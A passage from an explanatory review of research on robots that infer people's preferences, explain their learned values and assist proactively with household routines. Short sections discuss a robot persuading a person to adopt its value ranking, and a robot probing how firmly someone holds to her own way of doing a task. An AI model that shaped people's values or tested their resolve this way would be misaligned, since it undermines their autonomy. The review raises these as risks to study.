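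Suppose there is just one scout and two goals, time and gold, each with a weight of 0.5. Plans that include the scout's proposal have features (0.8, 0.2), and plans without it have (0.3, 0.7). Both score 0.5, so the scout gives acceptance a probability of 0.5 and expects average features of (0.55, 0.45). The player accepts. With β₁ and β₂ at 1 and η at 0.4:

- The direction g is (0.8, 0.2) − (0.55, 0.45) = (0.25, −0.25), and the literal update moves the weights to (0.60, 0.40). A rejection would have moved them to (0.40, 0.60).
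- If the true weights were (0.60, 0.40), a player who was trying to teach would accept with a probability of about 0.52, which makes the average g about (0.01, −0.01).
- The pedagogical term adds 0.32 × (0.24, −0.24), or about (0.08, −0.08), and the weights end at about (0.68, 0.32).

The same click has moved the scout's estimate nearly twice as far. The pedagogical term only lengthens the step when the reply is a single yes or no, but it can also change the step's direction when there are eight possible replies.

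The longer step helps only if the player is actually teaching. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced the update and proved that, under certain conditions, a learner that takes into account that its teacher is helpful makes at least as much progress as one that doesn't. In an experiment, 20 university students each taught both kinds of simulated learner small maps of good, bad and neutral tiles. They did this by repeatedly choosing the most helpful of ten arrows while seeing the learner's current estimates. The teacher-aware learner came closer to the true rewards, although the students taught it less well than a program did.

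Yuan, Zhou and colleagues then replaced the students with a program that picked arrows at random. The teacher-aware learner lost its advantage and its results varied much more, because it treated random choices as meaningful. A robot that treats Ana's every wave as a lesson would make the same mistake, since she may well be thinking about her toast when she waves it on.

### What explanations added

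The 2022 experiment kept the same learning rule and varied what the scouts told people. Participants were undergraduates who received course credit, and each got one of seven sets of weights at random. The proposals-only group saw the route and a sentence identifying the scout that proposed it. The brief-explanation group also read one sentence about the proposal's main benefit, such as the route being among the best 1% for saving time. The full-explanation group read all of this plus a message describing the route's drawbacks for the other goals and how the scouts' weights were changing.

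To measure agreement, Yuan and colleagues ranked the four goals by the scouts' weights and by the true weights, then computed Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. A correlation of 0.5 means that three quarters of the pairs of goals are in the right order, and 0.2 means that 60% are, though these percentages are only approximate when goals tie.

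| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Correlation between the scouts' weights and the true weights | about 0.2 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time (minutes) | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The scouts learned something in every group, but considerably more from people who had read explanations. The gap appeared by a quarter of the way through the game and lasted to the end. Since the scouts ran the same program throughout, the improvement must have come from people's replies.

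The difference between 0.4 and 0.5 was not significant. Participants also estimated the scouts' current weights at every second proposal, and from the halfway point the full-explanation group did this better than both other groups. The brief-explanation group beat the proposals-only group only at the end. The proposals-only group got no better at estimating the weights during the game, despite watching and answering the scouts for about 15 rounds. This is the best evidence here that Ana couldn't work out what her robot had learned just by watching it.

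Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons why understanding the scouts better didn't help people teach them better. The map and the three scouts may have used up people's attention. Or, because people had only eight replies to choose from, a rough idea of what the scouts had learned may have been enough to find the best one. If the second reason is right, full explanations could matter more for a robot that accepts richer feedback, such as speech.

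Explanations did not change trust, measured by participants' ratings of their confidence in the scouts and of how likely the scouts were to cause harm. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because the scouts always reached their destination in the end. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) compared a robot that assumed the person shared its reward function, one that learned the person's reward function but kept pursuing its own, and one that learned and adopted it. When the robot started with a good estimate of people's values, adopting the individual's values improved neither trust nor team performance. Without such an estimate, adopting them led to high trust and better ratings of performance, but objective performance stayed the same.

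The scout experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about homes. It involved real people but no physical robot, and participants didn't have to work out what they valued, because the percentages were on the screen. All three groups used the same learning rule, so the experiment can't show whether the pedagogical part of the likelihood helped. The only evidence from people that it helps comes from the study with 20 students. Yuan and colleagues also excluded 13 participants whose alignment scores were outliers, seven of them from the full-explanation group. Excluding people based on the outcome being measured can make differences between groups look clearer than they were.

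### Knowing what the other side believes

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, gave the two-way process a name, and Sanneman's doctoral thesis of the same title and year develops it. The robot infers a reward function from what the person does and explains what it has inferred. From the explanation, the person works out what the robot has got wrong and adjusts her teaching. (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, also use explanations to check and improve a learned reward.)

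To know whether this works, researchers need to measure how closely a person's reward function matches a robot's. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that many papers on value alignment define the term only loosely or not at all. Sanneman proposed four measures, tested them with people, and found that they reflect two underlying components, feature alignment (how similar the features and weights are) and policy alignment (how similar the resulting behaviour is).

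A robot can move Ana's mug as she wants without having learned her weights correctly. Her weights for an upright cup, closeness to the table and speed were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A robot with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would also choose "low and slow", even though it overestimates how much she cares about speed. She could predict what it will do with a mug and still be surprised by what it does with a laundry basket. She may miss this error if the robot only demonstrates its plans, but she has a chance to catch it if the robot states its weights.

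In most assistance games, the person is assumed to know the robot's belief. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, where the person estimates the belief from the robot's actions. Their method, a particle filter, starts with 100 guesses at what the robot might believe. After each step, it updates every guess using the two players' latest actions and gives more weight to guesses that would have led to what the robot just did. It then draws a new set of 100 from these guesses in proportion to their weights. For example, if the robot lifts Ana's mug high, the filter gives less weight to guesses that the robot already knows she minds height. Ana can then choose the action that best corrects the belief the robot seems to have.

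Li, Shi and colleagues tested this only with simulated people, in a cooking game and on a grid with good and bad spots. After repeated interaction, their robot was more confident of the person's true preference than robots using three earlier methods, and it earned the highest reward in the larger cooking games. But the simulated person's calculations also differed depending on the method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the robot's own reasoning.

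A further test varied the person's β. At 0.5, she acted too randomly for the robot to learn from her, and the two never reached a stable understanding. At 1, 5 and 10, her estimate of the robot's belief came to match the real one after about 260, 140 and 80 steps. But at 10, the most rational setting, the robot ended up with a less accurate idea of her values than at 5. Li, Shi and colleagues infer that a highly rational person is less inclined to take actions that teach. So Ana could know exactly what the robot believes about her even when that belief is wrong. Even the fastest simulated person needed about 80 exchanges, many more than the 15 or so rounds in the scout game, where the robots explained themselves.

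### When the person adapts too

All of these methods treat the person's values as fixed and have the robot adapt to them. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a robot that can also try to change how the person does the task. A person and a robot carry a table through a doorway, and one way of turning it works better than the other. If the person prefers the worse way, the robot can insist on the better one and see whether she switches. It uses her response to estimate her adaptability, the probability that she will switch to the robot's way. It guides adaptable people towards the better way and follows the preference of the others. In experiments, teams were more effective with this robot than with one that only adapted to the person, and people kept their trust in the robot.

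The method requires someone to define the "better way" in advance. That is easy enough for a table in a doorway. But if Ana insists on carrying her own cup to the table, a robot that counted only time and spills would classify her way as worse and might start testing how firmly she holds to it.

### The cost of explaining, and the risk of persuading

Explanations take time and attention. In the scout game, people given full explanations played for about ten minutes longer than those given brief ones, over roughly the same number of rounds, but the scouts did not learn significantly more from them. In Sanneman's experiments, across tasks of varying difficulty, complete information about a robot's reward function also tended to come with a higher workload. However, *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman,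 Tucker and Shah, 2023) cites some studies in which explanations raised people's workload, others in which they lowered it by supplying information people needed, and others in which they made little difference.

One remedy is to explain in broader terms. The robot could tell Ana "I keep hot things low and level" instead of listing its weights for height, tilt and speed. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah generate such summaries by looking for groupings that maximize

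information about the reward − λ × information about the features

Both quantities are in bits, and a larger λ (lambda) gives a simpler, coarser summary. In experiments on two simulated tasks, people reported a higher workload when explanations were more complex, and they understood the reward's features less well when a summary predicted the reward less accurately. How well they could judge the right behaviour depended on the summary's accuracy in only one task, possibly because the pictures in the other were harder to read.

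The risk of persuasion is harder to measure. Suppose the robot takes over the kettle and tells Ana it did so because safety matters most to her. If she has never weighed safety against doing things for herself, she may accept the robot's ranking. Every measure of alignment would then improve, even though the robot had changed her values instead of learning them. The scout game couldn't have revealed this, because participants had the true percentages in front of them. Its brief explanations mentioned only the benefits of a proposal, as an advertisement would, and the program adjusted its explanations to participants' satisfaction ratings. Trust didn't rise as a result, but people can be satisfied with an explanation just because it sounds agreeable.

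Researchers could test for persuasion directly by having a robot argue for something they know a person doesn't want and counting how often the person agrees. The nearest evidence comes from two experiments on selective explanations in decision-support software, in which people saw only the parts of a program's reasoning that they or a panel of similar users considered relevant. The results suggest this can reduce over-reliance on the program, though part of the benefit seems to have come from letting people give input. If the same holds for robots, Ana's should ask what matters to her before it describes her values to her.

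## Working out what a person is doing now and helping with it

Questions, explanations and step-by-step instructions all take up Ana's attention. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) add in *Assistance Without Interruption* that waiting for each command can also make a robot inefficient. People often help without being asked. In an example from Buyukgoz and colleagues, someone who sees a stranger holding rubbish and looking around points out the bin. Psychologists have observed similar helpfulness in infants.

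A task already under way is a good place for a robot to start helping, because the person's actions are evidence of what she needs. But a robot that guesses wrongly can fetch the wrong thing or get in the way, and Zhang and colleagues note that people who are interrupted also have more difficulty when they resume the task. The robot has to estimate the person's goal and find something useful to do while it is still unsure.

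### Inverse planning

To use Bayes' rule, the robot needs the probability of the person's action under each possible goal. Inverse planning computes these probabilities with a planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The robot lists the goals the person might have, plans how it would reach each one in her place, and assigns more probability to the goals for which her actions make sense.

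Suppose Ana stands in the kitchen doorway. The kettle is on the left, the cereal is on the right, and soup needs things from both sides. She turns left. For each goal, the planner counts the steps she would take if she went left first and if she went right first. The noisily rational model, here with β at 0.5, turns the difference into the probability that she would turn left if she had that goal. The numbers are made up.

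| Goal | Steps if she goes left first | Steps if she goes right first | Chance of going left | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 6 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Cereal | 9 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Soup | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

Going left saves her four steps if she wants tea and wastes four if she wants cereal, so when she goes left, the robot raises its estimate that she wants tea and lowers its estimate that she wants cereal. If her sister moves the kettle to the other side, the planner produces new step counts and the robot draws the opposite conclusion from the same movement, without retraining. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) compares inverse planning with neural networks that infer a goal directly from observed actions. The networks are faster, but inverse planning often does better in unfamiliar situations.

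The method works only if Ana's real goal is on the list. Otherwise, the robot will explain her behaviour with whichever listed goal fits best. If she turned left to open a window, this robot would still conclude that she probably wants tea. Planning for every goal also takes time, and the number of possible household goals grows quickly.

### Helping before the goal is certain

Puig and colleagues built a test environment with five kinds of chore, such as setting the table and stocking the fridge. Counting the different objects, quantities and places to put them, these chores give 661 distinct goals. Their program, NOPA (neurally-guided online probabilistic assistance), plans for only a sample of them:

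- A neural network compares the home at the start with the home now and proposes 20 goals. It ignores the order of the changes in between, because it learned from episodes in which one agent worked alone, and a helper would alter that order.
- For each proposal, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps.
- When she acts, the program keeps the proposals whose predicted steps include that action and discards the others. When none are left, or the 15 steps have run out, the network proposes 20 new goals.

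The remaining proposals represent the robot's belief. If half of them involve a plate on the dining table, the probability that she will need a plate there is 0.5. This is cruder than the calculation for Ana's turn to the left, because an action either fits a predicted plan or doesn't. But several proposals can share a goal and have different plans, so the program can allow for more than one way of doing a chore.

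NOPA then looks for a useful subgoal, a single change such as getting a plate onto a table. It scores each one, with the weights Puig and colleagues chose, as

value = p × (her steps − robot's steps) − robot's steps − 5 × added disorder

Here p is the probability that the subgoal is needed. The bracket counts as zero if the robot would be slower than the person. Added disorder is how much further the home would end up from its starting state.

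Suppose Ana has taken out two forks. The robot is sure she will need plates but can't tell whether she is going to the dining table or the coffee table. The step counts are again made up, and moving one plate adds 1 to the disorder.

| Subgoal | p | Her steps | Robot's steps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a plate on the dining table | 0.5 | 40 | 8 | 3 |
| Put a plate in her hands | 1.0 | 30 | 7 | 11 |

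Handing her the plate is useful at either table, just as filling the kettle is useful when Ana might want either tea or soup. If the probability of the dining table rises above 0.75, it is better for the robot to put the plate there itself. Leaving everything in its starting place has a value of 0, so the robot stands and watches until some subgoal scores higher. The disorder term also gives it a reason to clean up after its own mistakes. In one run, the helper picked up a fork, then put it back when the evidence began to show that the table had enough.

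Puig and colleagues tested NOPA in 100 episodes set in two simulated apartments that were not in its training data. They measured speedup, which is the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number needed with help, minus 1. A helper that knew the true goal set the upper bound with a speedup of 1.29, meaning the chore took about 44% as many steps as it took the person alone. NOPA was the fastest of the helpers that had to infer the goal.

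A helper that acted on the single most probable goal did worse than NOPA, and the gap was larger when the network had learned from 300 episodes instead of 6,000. Removing the inverse planning step also greatly reduced the speedup, because the network's bad proposals were no longer filtered out. Another helper ignored the person's behaviour and chose subgoals that would be useful under randomly drawn goals. It gave little speedup, so choosing subgoals that serve many goals is not enough if the person doesn't have most of those goals.

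In these episodes, a program played the person using the same planner that NOPA uses to predict people, which is close to the best possible case for inverse planning. Puig and colleagues therefore ran 40 more trials in which ten people controlled the on-screen character, either alone or with one of three helpers. The helpers ranked in the same order as before. NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated person, though a test on ten episodes could easily miss a moderate difference. The simulation also gave both the person and the helper complete knowledge of where everything was, whereas Ana's robot would not know what is behind a cupboard door.

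### Acting on a forecast

Suppose Ana is making tea while a pan boils dry behind her. A robot that acts only on her intention won't turn off the heat under the pan, because that isn't part of making tea. Buyukgoz and colleagues built one program that acts on a person's intentions and another that acts on predictions of what will happen, then combined them.

The four goals in the intention program are hiking, walking the dog, watching television and reading. Hiking, for example, requires a backpack, a compass and a water bottle, and the person has to be outside. The program finds the shortest plan for each goal from the current situation. Once one goal stands out, the robot carries out the next step of that plan or, if only the person can take that step, tells them what to do.

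The prediction program has a model of how the situation could develop if the robot did nothing and a desirability score between 0 and 1 for each situation, but no information about goals. It searches up to two steps ahead for bad situations that the robot could repair or prevent. In the case study, a simulated person has breakfast and then packs for a hike while the weather gets worse.

| Situation | Intention program | Prediction program |
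|---|---|---|
| The person is having breakfast in good weather | Does nothing, since all four goals are possible | Plans to clear the dishes afterwards |
| The person has taken the backpack, and the dishes are dirty | Infers a hike and brings the water bottle | Puts the dishes in the dishwasher |
| The hiking things are packed, and rain or hail is coming | Tells the person they are ready to leave | Warns the person about the weather |

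The robot needs the intention program to help with the packing and the prediction program to warn the person about the hail before they go out.

Buyukgoz and colleagues combine them by scoring every possible action on one scale. An action that addresses the present situation scores the lower of two numbers: how undesirable the situation is now, and how desirable it would be afterwards. Dirty dishes reduce the situation's desirability to 0.6, which makes it 0.4 undesirable, so clearing them can score at most 0.4. An unmet intention does not normally lower desirability, so when the combined program recognises one, it lowers the desirability of the current situation, for instance from 0.7 to 0.1, and raises that of the situation the helpful action would bring about. Fetching something for the hike can then score up to 0.9, and in the case study the water bottle came before the dishes.

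That order depends on numbers a designer typed in. Buyukgoz and colleagues point out that the robot would have done the dishes first if the model had rated dirty dishes as worse. In effect, the desirability scores are the person's values, and the program doesn't learn them. If Ana doesn't mind dishes in the sink but hates to be warned about the weather, her robot would need different scores. The study used typed input, with no robot or participants, to illustrate the difference between the two approaches, and it gives no success rate.

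### Choosing the moment

These programs all need someone to write down the possible goals, or a model of the home, in advance. Language models may reduce that work because they have learned the usual order of steps from large amounts of text. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this knowledge is enough to choose both a useful action and a good moment for it.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark gives the program a written list of everything the person is going to do, such as finding a tomato, washing it, taking it to the counter and cutting it, and a list of things the robot could do. The program has to pair a robot action with a step in the person's plan, for example bringing the knife to the counter while the person washes the tomato, or have the robot do nothing. The benchmark treats the person's plan as fixed, so the robot can only fit its actions around it.

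In 44.7% of cases, the language model GPT-4 chose the pair of human step and robot action that the researchers had marked as best. Better prompting raised this to up to 63.1%. Zhang and colleagues' method keeps the 20 robot actions closest in meaning to the person's steps, then uses a small trained network to score each combination of step and action. The method was right in 81.3% of cases and saved the simulated person an average of 29.4 small steps per task, compared with 9.9 for GPT-4 alone.

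Part of that lead comes from training, because the network had learned from 2,000 episodes labelled in the same way as the tests, whereas GPT-4 had at most a few examples in its prompt. There were also only seven test tasks. A more basic limit for Ana is that the program receives her whole plan beforehand, so it works out when to help without having to infer what she plans to do. The simulated person also follows a script whatever the robot does, so the results cannot show whether a real person would have felt interrupted. Zhang and colleagues also tried the system on a physical robot, which moved a bin closer to someone slicing an apple and helped to clear a table, but these were only demonstrations.

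### Reasoning when the scene changes

A robot that doesn't know a person's plan has to infer it from what it can see, and must also decide when to do so. *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that does this each time the person finishes changing something on a tabletop. When a camera shows that someone has moved an object and the scene is still again, the program sends a vision-language model images from before and after the change, with the objects numbered in the second. The model returns a short list of commands, such as "pick up object 8" and "place it to the right of object 1", or a command to wait. A separate controller works out the coordinates, moves the arm and checks the result.

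In their first experiment, from March 2026, a person laid out an unfinished sum with number blocks, such as "2 + 3 =". The robot had to add the right answer if it was among the spare blocks, and otherwise wait and report that no block would fit. Each version of the system had 20 trials with the answer available and 20 without it.

| What the model received | Added the right block | Waited when no block fitted |
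|---|---|---|
| Images before and after the change | 95% | 60% |
| Image after the change only | 60% | 25% |
| Short runs of video frames at regular intervals | 65% | 35% |
| Image after the change, plus an instruction to complete the sum | 95% | 40% |

The image from before the change clearly helped. With only the later image, the model often failed to identify what the person had just done. The comparison with the version that used instructions was less fair, because that version didn't get the earlier image. The full system still acted in 8 of the 20 trials where it should have waited. In seven of these, the scene didn't give the model enough evidence that the sum was impossible, and it typically proposed something else, such as tidying up blocks that the person had just placed.

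*Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (Liu, Su and colleagues, October 2026), a larger test by the same group, added two tasks. In one, a person sorts three of four items onto a fruit mat and a vegetable mat, and the robot places the fourth. In the other, the person puts down a peeler, and the robot moves the potato to the cutting board. The new system can also ask the person to choose. It follows the model's written reasoning and settles on an object once the model has named it three times in a row. If the reasoning ends before then, the system usually gives the person a short menu of the candidates, with waiting as an option.

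In 95.0% of 120 events, the robot either did the right thing or asked a question that led to it. It made no errors on the sums or the peeler, but failed in 20% of the sorting trials, sometimes by choosing the right item and putting it down beside the mat. A decision took about 9 to 11 seconds. When the program consulted the model every second or every two seconds, instead of waiting for an event to end, the success rate fell to about 30%. The images then often showed a half-finished movement, and the robot's plan was out of date by the time it acted.

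### What a vague remark adds

Ana may also say something that isn't quite a request, such as "I could do with something warm". Inverse planning can treat the remark as one more piece of evidence:

P(goal | action and remark) ∝ P(remark | goal) × P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose she says it just after turning left, when the robot's beliefs are 0.76 for tea, 0.06 for cereal and 0.17 for soup. If someone who wants tea or soup has a 0.3 chance of making the remark, and someone who wants cereal has a 0.01 chance, the new beliefs are about 0.81 for tea, 0.18 for soup and almost nothing for cereal. The robot can't use the remark to tell whether she wants tea or soup, but it is now nearly certain that she needs hot water. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program used the same idea when it considered someone's likely goal to work out how many forks to bring.

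Liu and colleagues tested how much such hints help a vision-language model. In the October experiment, all versions saw the images from before and after the change. One version also got a broad request, such as "Help the human organize the items on the table", and another got the exact rule for the task. The model responded appropriately in 95.0% of events with no request, 90.8% with the broad request and 95.8% with the exact rule. Neither difference in failures was statistically significant. In these tasks, the scene already contained most of what the robot needed. For example, a sum laid out in blocks has the same answer whoever lays it out. The scene is less likely to contain enough information when the goal depends on a person's tastes.

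The wording of a request sometimes mattered more than whether there was one. When the researchers asked for an item of "the same kind", the model often took this to mean an identical object, and in 28 of 60 trials it did nothing when it should have helped. Changing the phrase to "same category" cut these failures to 6. In another check, "the block showing 6" could also describe a block that was already part of the sum. The model took it to mean that block in 20 of 60 trials, but in none once the request said that the block was in the back row. Ana would have no reason to expect such small changes to matter, and few people word everyday requests that carefully.

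### When there is nothing to do

The 95% result comes only from scenes in which exactly one action was right. Liu and colleagues also ran 60 trials in which the correct response was to wait, either because no spare block completed the sum or because the person put down a scoop that was no use for anything on the table. Although the model's instructions said that waiting could be correct, it still picked something up in 14 of these trials, sometimes just an object near the scoop. The system's design may contribute to this, because the model can no longer choose to wait once it has named the same object three times.

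Requests made the problem worse. The robot acted wrongly in 30 of the 60 trials when given the exact rule for the task and in 24 when given the broad request, although the increase with the broad request fell just short of statistical significance. A request for help implies that help is needed, and this seems to have influenced the model's response even when the table showed otherwise. Moments when no help is needed are much more common in a kitchen than they were in the main test, since Ana usually needs nothing from the robot when she puts down a spoon.

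## Learning daily routines and helping ahead of need

A robot that waits for Ana to turn towards the kettle can only help with tea she has already started making. To have breakfast on the table before she comes into the kitchen, it has to know her habits. Patel and Chernova point out that inferring goals from current actions isn't enough for this. A robot that starts each day with the same beliefs about everybody can't predict from the time of day that a particular person will want coffee at eight, and it won't bring the sugar until she has reached for it. Researchers therefore have the robot watch for days or weeks to learn what the person usually does and when.

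### A home as a changing graph

The robot can record a home as a graph, which lists objects and places and links each object to the place where it is. An object can also serve as a place, as when a spoon is in a bowl. The robot makes a new graph every ten minutes, and the differences between two graphs show what Ana has moved. Part of one quick breakfast might look like this:

| Time | Bowl | Milk | Spoon |
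|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | cupboard | fridge | drawer |
| 8:10 | table | fridge | drawer |
| 8:20 | table | table | bowl |
| 8:30 | sink | fridge | sink |

*Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022) introduced HOMER, a set of simulated routines that run for several weeks in five households, because the available recordings of object locations covered only a few hours. Volunteers and paid workers online described how and when they do everyday activities, and a program combined their answers into the days of fictional residents.

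Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023), in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, found these residents too regular because each always did a given activity the same way. Their revised version, HOMER+, has three households and 24 activities. Most activities now have variants, so a resident who usually eats cereal sometimes has oatmeal.

### Predicting the next movement

SLaTe-PRO, the program that Patel and colleagues built, learns from 60 days of observation in each household. It then predicts what the resident will move in the next half hour, in steps of ten minutes:

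- One neural network compares the current arrangement of objects with the previous one and condenses the changes into 16 numbers. Another converts the name of the person's current activity, such as "having breakfast", into 16 numbers of the same kind. The program averages the two sets.
- A further network takes all the sets from earlier in the day, together with the time, and predicts the next set. The history helps because someone who had breakfast two hours ago is unlikely to have it again.
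- The last network combines the predicted numbers with the current arrangement. For every object, it gives the probability of each place where the object could be ten minutes later.
- The program repeats the prediction until it has covered the half hour. For each object, it finds the step at which the object is least likely to be in its current place, and uses the probabilities at that step to predict where it will go.

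To score the predictions, the researchers compare them with the moves that the resident made. Precision is the share of predicted moves that happened, and recall is the share of actual moves that the robot predicted. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Ana moves four things in half an hour, and the robot predicts three moves, two of them correctly. A prediction is correct only if both the object and the destination are right. Precision is then 2/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.57.

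SLaTe-PRO's own score was also 0.57, averaged over ten new days in each household, compared with 0.43 for the 2022 program. Some of that gain came from extra information. The older program received only the positions of objects, and SLaTe-PRO scored 0.52 when it had no more than that. The names of activities added the rest, and it was nearly enough for the program to have them three quarters of the time. (Letting the robot ask questions raised the score to 0.60.)

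Regular habits are much easier to predict. F1 was 0.22 lower for activities whose start times had a standard deviation above an hour than for those below half an hour. One resident used toothpaste at almost the same time every day, and every program scored 0.97 on it. For many irregular choices, Patel and colleagues found no cue in the data, so even a perfect program could only guess from how often each option occurs. This kind of prediction would suit Ana's morning pills better than her occasional soup.

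The researchers also tested SLaTe-PRO on invented days that broke the resident's routine. When she was away, the robot still set out breakfast and cleared it up. When she had breakfast in bed, it treated the dishes as misplaced and tried to return them to where she usually used them. It didn't move unrelated objects at random, but its behavior would still be a problem for someone who was ill and wanted to keep her tray.

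A much simpler method does nearly as well on these routines. *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub, 2026) describes a method that counts which activity followed each sequence of earlier activities, and does the same for objects. If today's sequence is new, the method uses a shorter one. Counting alone had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.74 for SLaTe-PRO. Consulting a language model when the counts were inconclusive raised the score to 0.73. These scores measure predictions of the next activity and the next object, so they are not comparable with 0.57. The combined method took about 8 seconds to train, while SLaTe-PRO took more than three hours.

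The small gap may reflect the simulated routines more than the methods. In HOMER+, objects move only because the resident is doing one of the 24 activities. Gonzalez and colleagues note that in real homes people also tidy up, and pets and toddlers move things. A robot would also move things as it helped, and the records contain no examples of that either.

### When the resident can react

All these scores come from offline evaluation against a fixed record. If SLaTe-PRO wrongly predicts that Ana will take her laptop to the sofa, its score drops a little, but the record still has the laptop on the desk at the next step. A real robot acting on that prediction would have carried the laptop to the sofa. Ana would then have to fetch it or work there, and the robot would have to predict her next move in a home it had rearranged.

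Patel and Chernova measured the difference with a closed-loop evaluation, in which each day continues from whatever the robot has done. They ran the HOMER+ routines in a simulator with two kinds of resident. The scripted resident follows the recorded routine, but skips moves the robot has already made and collects misplaced objects from wherever they are. A language model, GPT-4o mini, plays the other resident. When the robot's action doesn't match the resident's next planned move, the model receives the day's events and the plan for the next two hours, then chooses whether to leave the object, put it back or take it straight to where the resident will need it.

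They tested SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, a 2025 program that Bartoli, Doğan and Leite designed to keep learning as a household's habits change. Both programs retrained every five days on everything that had happened so far, including the robot's own actions. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Program | Offline | Closed loop, scripted resident | Closed loop, language-model resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 |
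| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 |

The offline and closed-loop scores measure slightly different things. Offline, a success is a correct prediction. In the closed loop, a success is a move that the robot saved the resident, and a false alarm is one that she had to undo or correct. Even a robot that knew all her future moves and made each one a time step early scored only 0.651 with the scripted resident and 0.617 with the language model, because it couldn't get ahead of moves that followed each other quickly. The realistic maximum is therefore a little over 0.6, and both programs still fell far short of it.

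SLaTe-PRO's offline score of 0.634 differs from the 0.57 that Patel and colleagues reported on the same dataset, so small differences between papers mean little. STREAK's score of 0.002 with the language-model resident comes from a restricted version, which Patel and Chernova had to limit to two actions per time step to keep its behaviour under control.

### Why the errors compound

Offline scores depend on the home looking as it did in the training records and on the person's goals staying the same. Patel and Chernova argue that an active robot undermines both assumptions.

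The home begins to drift with the robot's first mistake. If the laptop is on the sofa and the breakfast bowl is already in the sink, SLaTe-PRO may be facing an arrangement that never occurred in its 60 days of observation. Its next prediction is then less reliable, and another mistake makes the arrangement stranger still. In Patel and Chernova's mathematical model, the robot makes an error with probability ε (epsilon) at each step, and every error raises ε by a fixed amount k until it reaches 1. If the starting rate is ε₀, the number of errors it takes before every action is wrong is

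(1 − ε₀) / k

With made-up values of 0.1 for ε₀ and 0.05 for k, the robot gets everything wrong after 18 errors, which takes about 51 steps. The first error takes ten steps on average, but the last few take little more than one step each. A robot whose error rate stayed at 0.1 would have made about five errors in the same time.

This model is pessimistic because nothing in it lowers the error rate, whereas Ana would put her laptop back on the desk. But her repairs also enter the robot's training data, along with the mistakes that made them necessary. In another test with the scripted resident, SLaTe-PRO watched without acting until the last five days, so it learned from an undisturbed routine. It then saved the resident 24.2% of her moves, after subtracting any she made to undo its actions. When it had acted and retrained throughout, it saved 16.6%. STREAK did better when it had acted and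 retrained throughout, saving 20.3% compared with 0.4% after only watching. Patel and Chernova attribute this to its ability to learn from changing data. Leaving the robot's rejected actions out of the training data reduced the moves saved by 14.3 percentage points.

A robot's help can change a person's goals by giving her time for something else. In Patel and Chernova's example, a busy person always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns for breakfast. Once the robot takes over the toast and hash browns, she has time to make a vegetable omelette instead of scrambled eggs. A robot that has learned only the old breakfast won't bring the vegetables. Patel and Chernova prove that the best robot that allows for such changes does at least as well as the best robot for the recorded goals, and strictly better whenever the person takes up new goals that the other robot serves badly. Offline evaluation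 can't measure this advantage, because the recorded data don't include the new goals, such as making the omelette.

Their experiment barely tests this second effect, though. The language-model resident can do a planned task sooner but can't add a new one, and the scripted resident never changes plans. SLaTe-PRO's score still fell to 0.264 with the scripted resident, so drift and the change in scoring must account for most of the drop.

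### From movements to goals

Patel and Chernova designed their own program, GAP (grounding, anticipation and planning), to cope with these effects. SLaTe-PRO predicts the movements of objects directly, while GAP first works out which goals the movements serve. If Ana leaves her bowl on the counter instead of the table, GAP can still recognise that she is having breakfast. It works in five steps:

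1. It names the goals. A language model reads the log of each past day, divides it into episodes and gives each one a name. It reuses earlier names where they fit, and can merge or change them. For example, "cereal for breakfast" becomes "cereal or oatmeal breakfast" after the first day with oatmeal.
2. It builds a task graph for each goal. Each point in the graph is a move, such as taking the milk to the table, with a record of how often it happens and how long after the start. The links give the probability that one move follows another.
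3. It infers the current goals with a particle filter, which here maintains 1,000 guesses about what the person is doing. Each guess can include up to three unfinished goals. When Ana takes out the milk, a guess gains weight if this continues one of its goals or would plausibly begin a new one at that time of day.
4. It predicts later goals. A neural network uses the sequence of goals so far to estimate which one will come next and when it will start.
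5. It chooses an action. From the current and predicted goals, GAP lists the moves with a probability above 0.1. It favours moves that are due soon, whose earlier steps are complete and which the person has accepted in the past. If she has just undone a move, it becomes less likely to repeat that move the same day.

GAP initially considers a move up to 30 minutes before the person would make it. It extends this limit by about 1.7 minutes after each success and shortens it by about 3.3 minutes each time she reverses or overrides a move. The limit therefore shrinks over time only if more than about one move in three goes wrong, which seems like a lot of mistakes for someone with weak hands who has to carry things back.

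The closed-loop results use two measures, both expressed as a percentage of the moves the resident would have made without a robot. Net moves saved are the moves she could skip, minus the extra ones she made to undo the robot's actions. Perturbed moves are those she still had to make but had to start from the wrong place, for example because the robot had put her bowl on another shelf.

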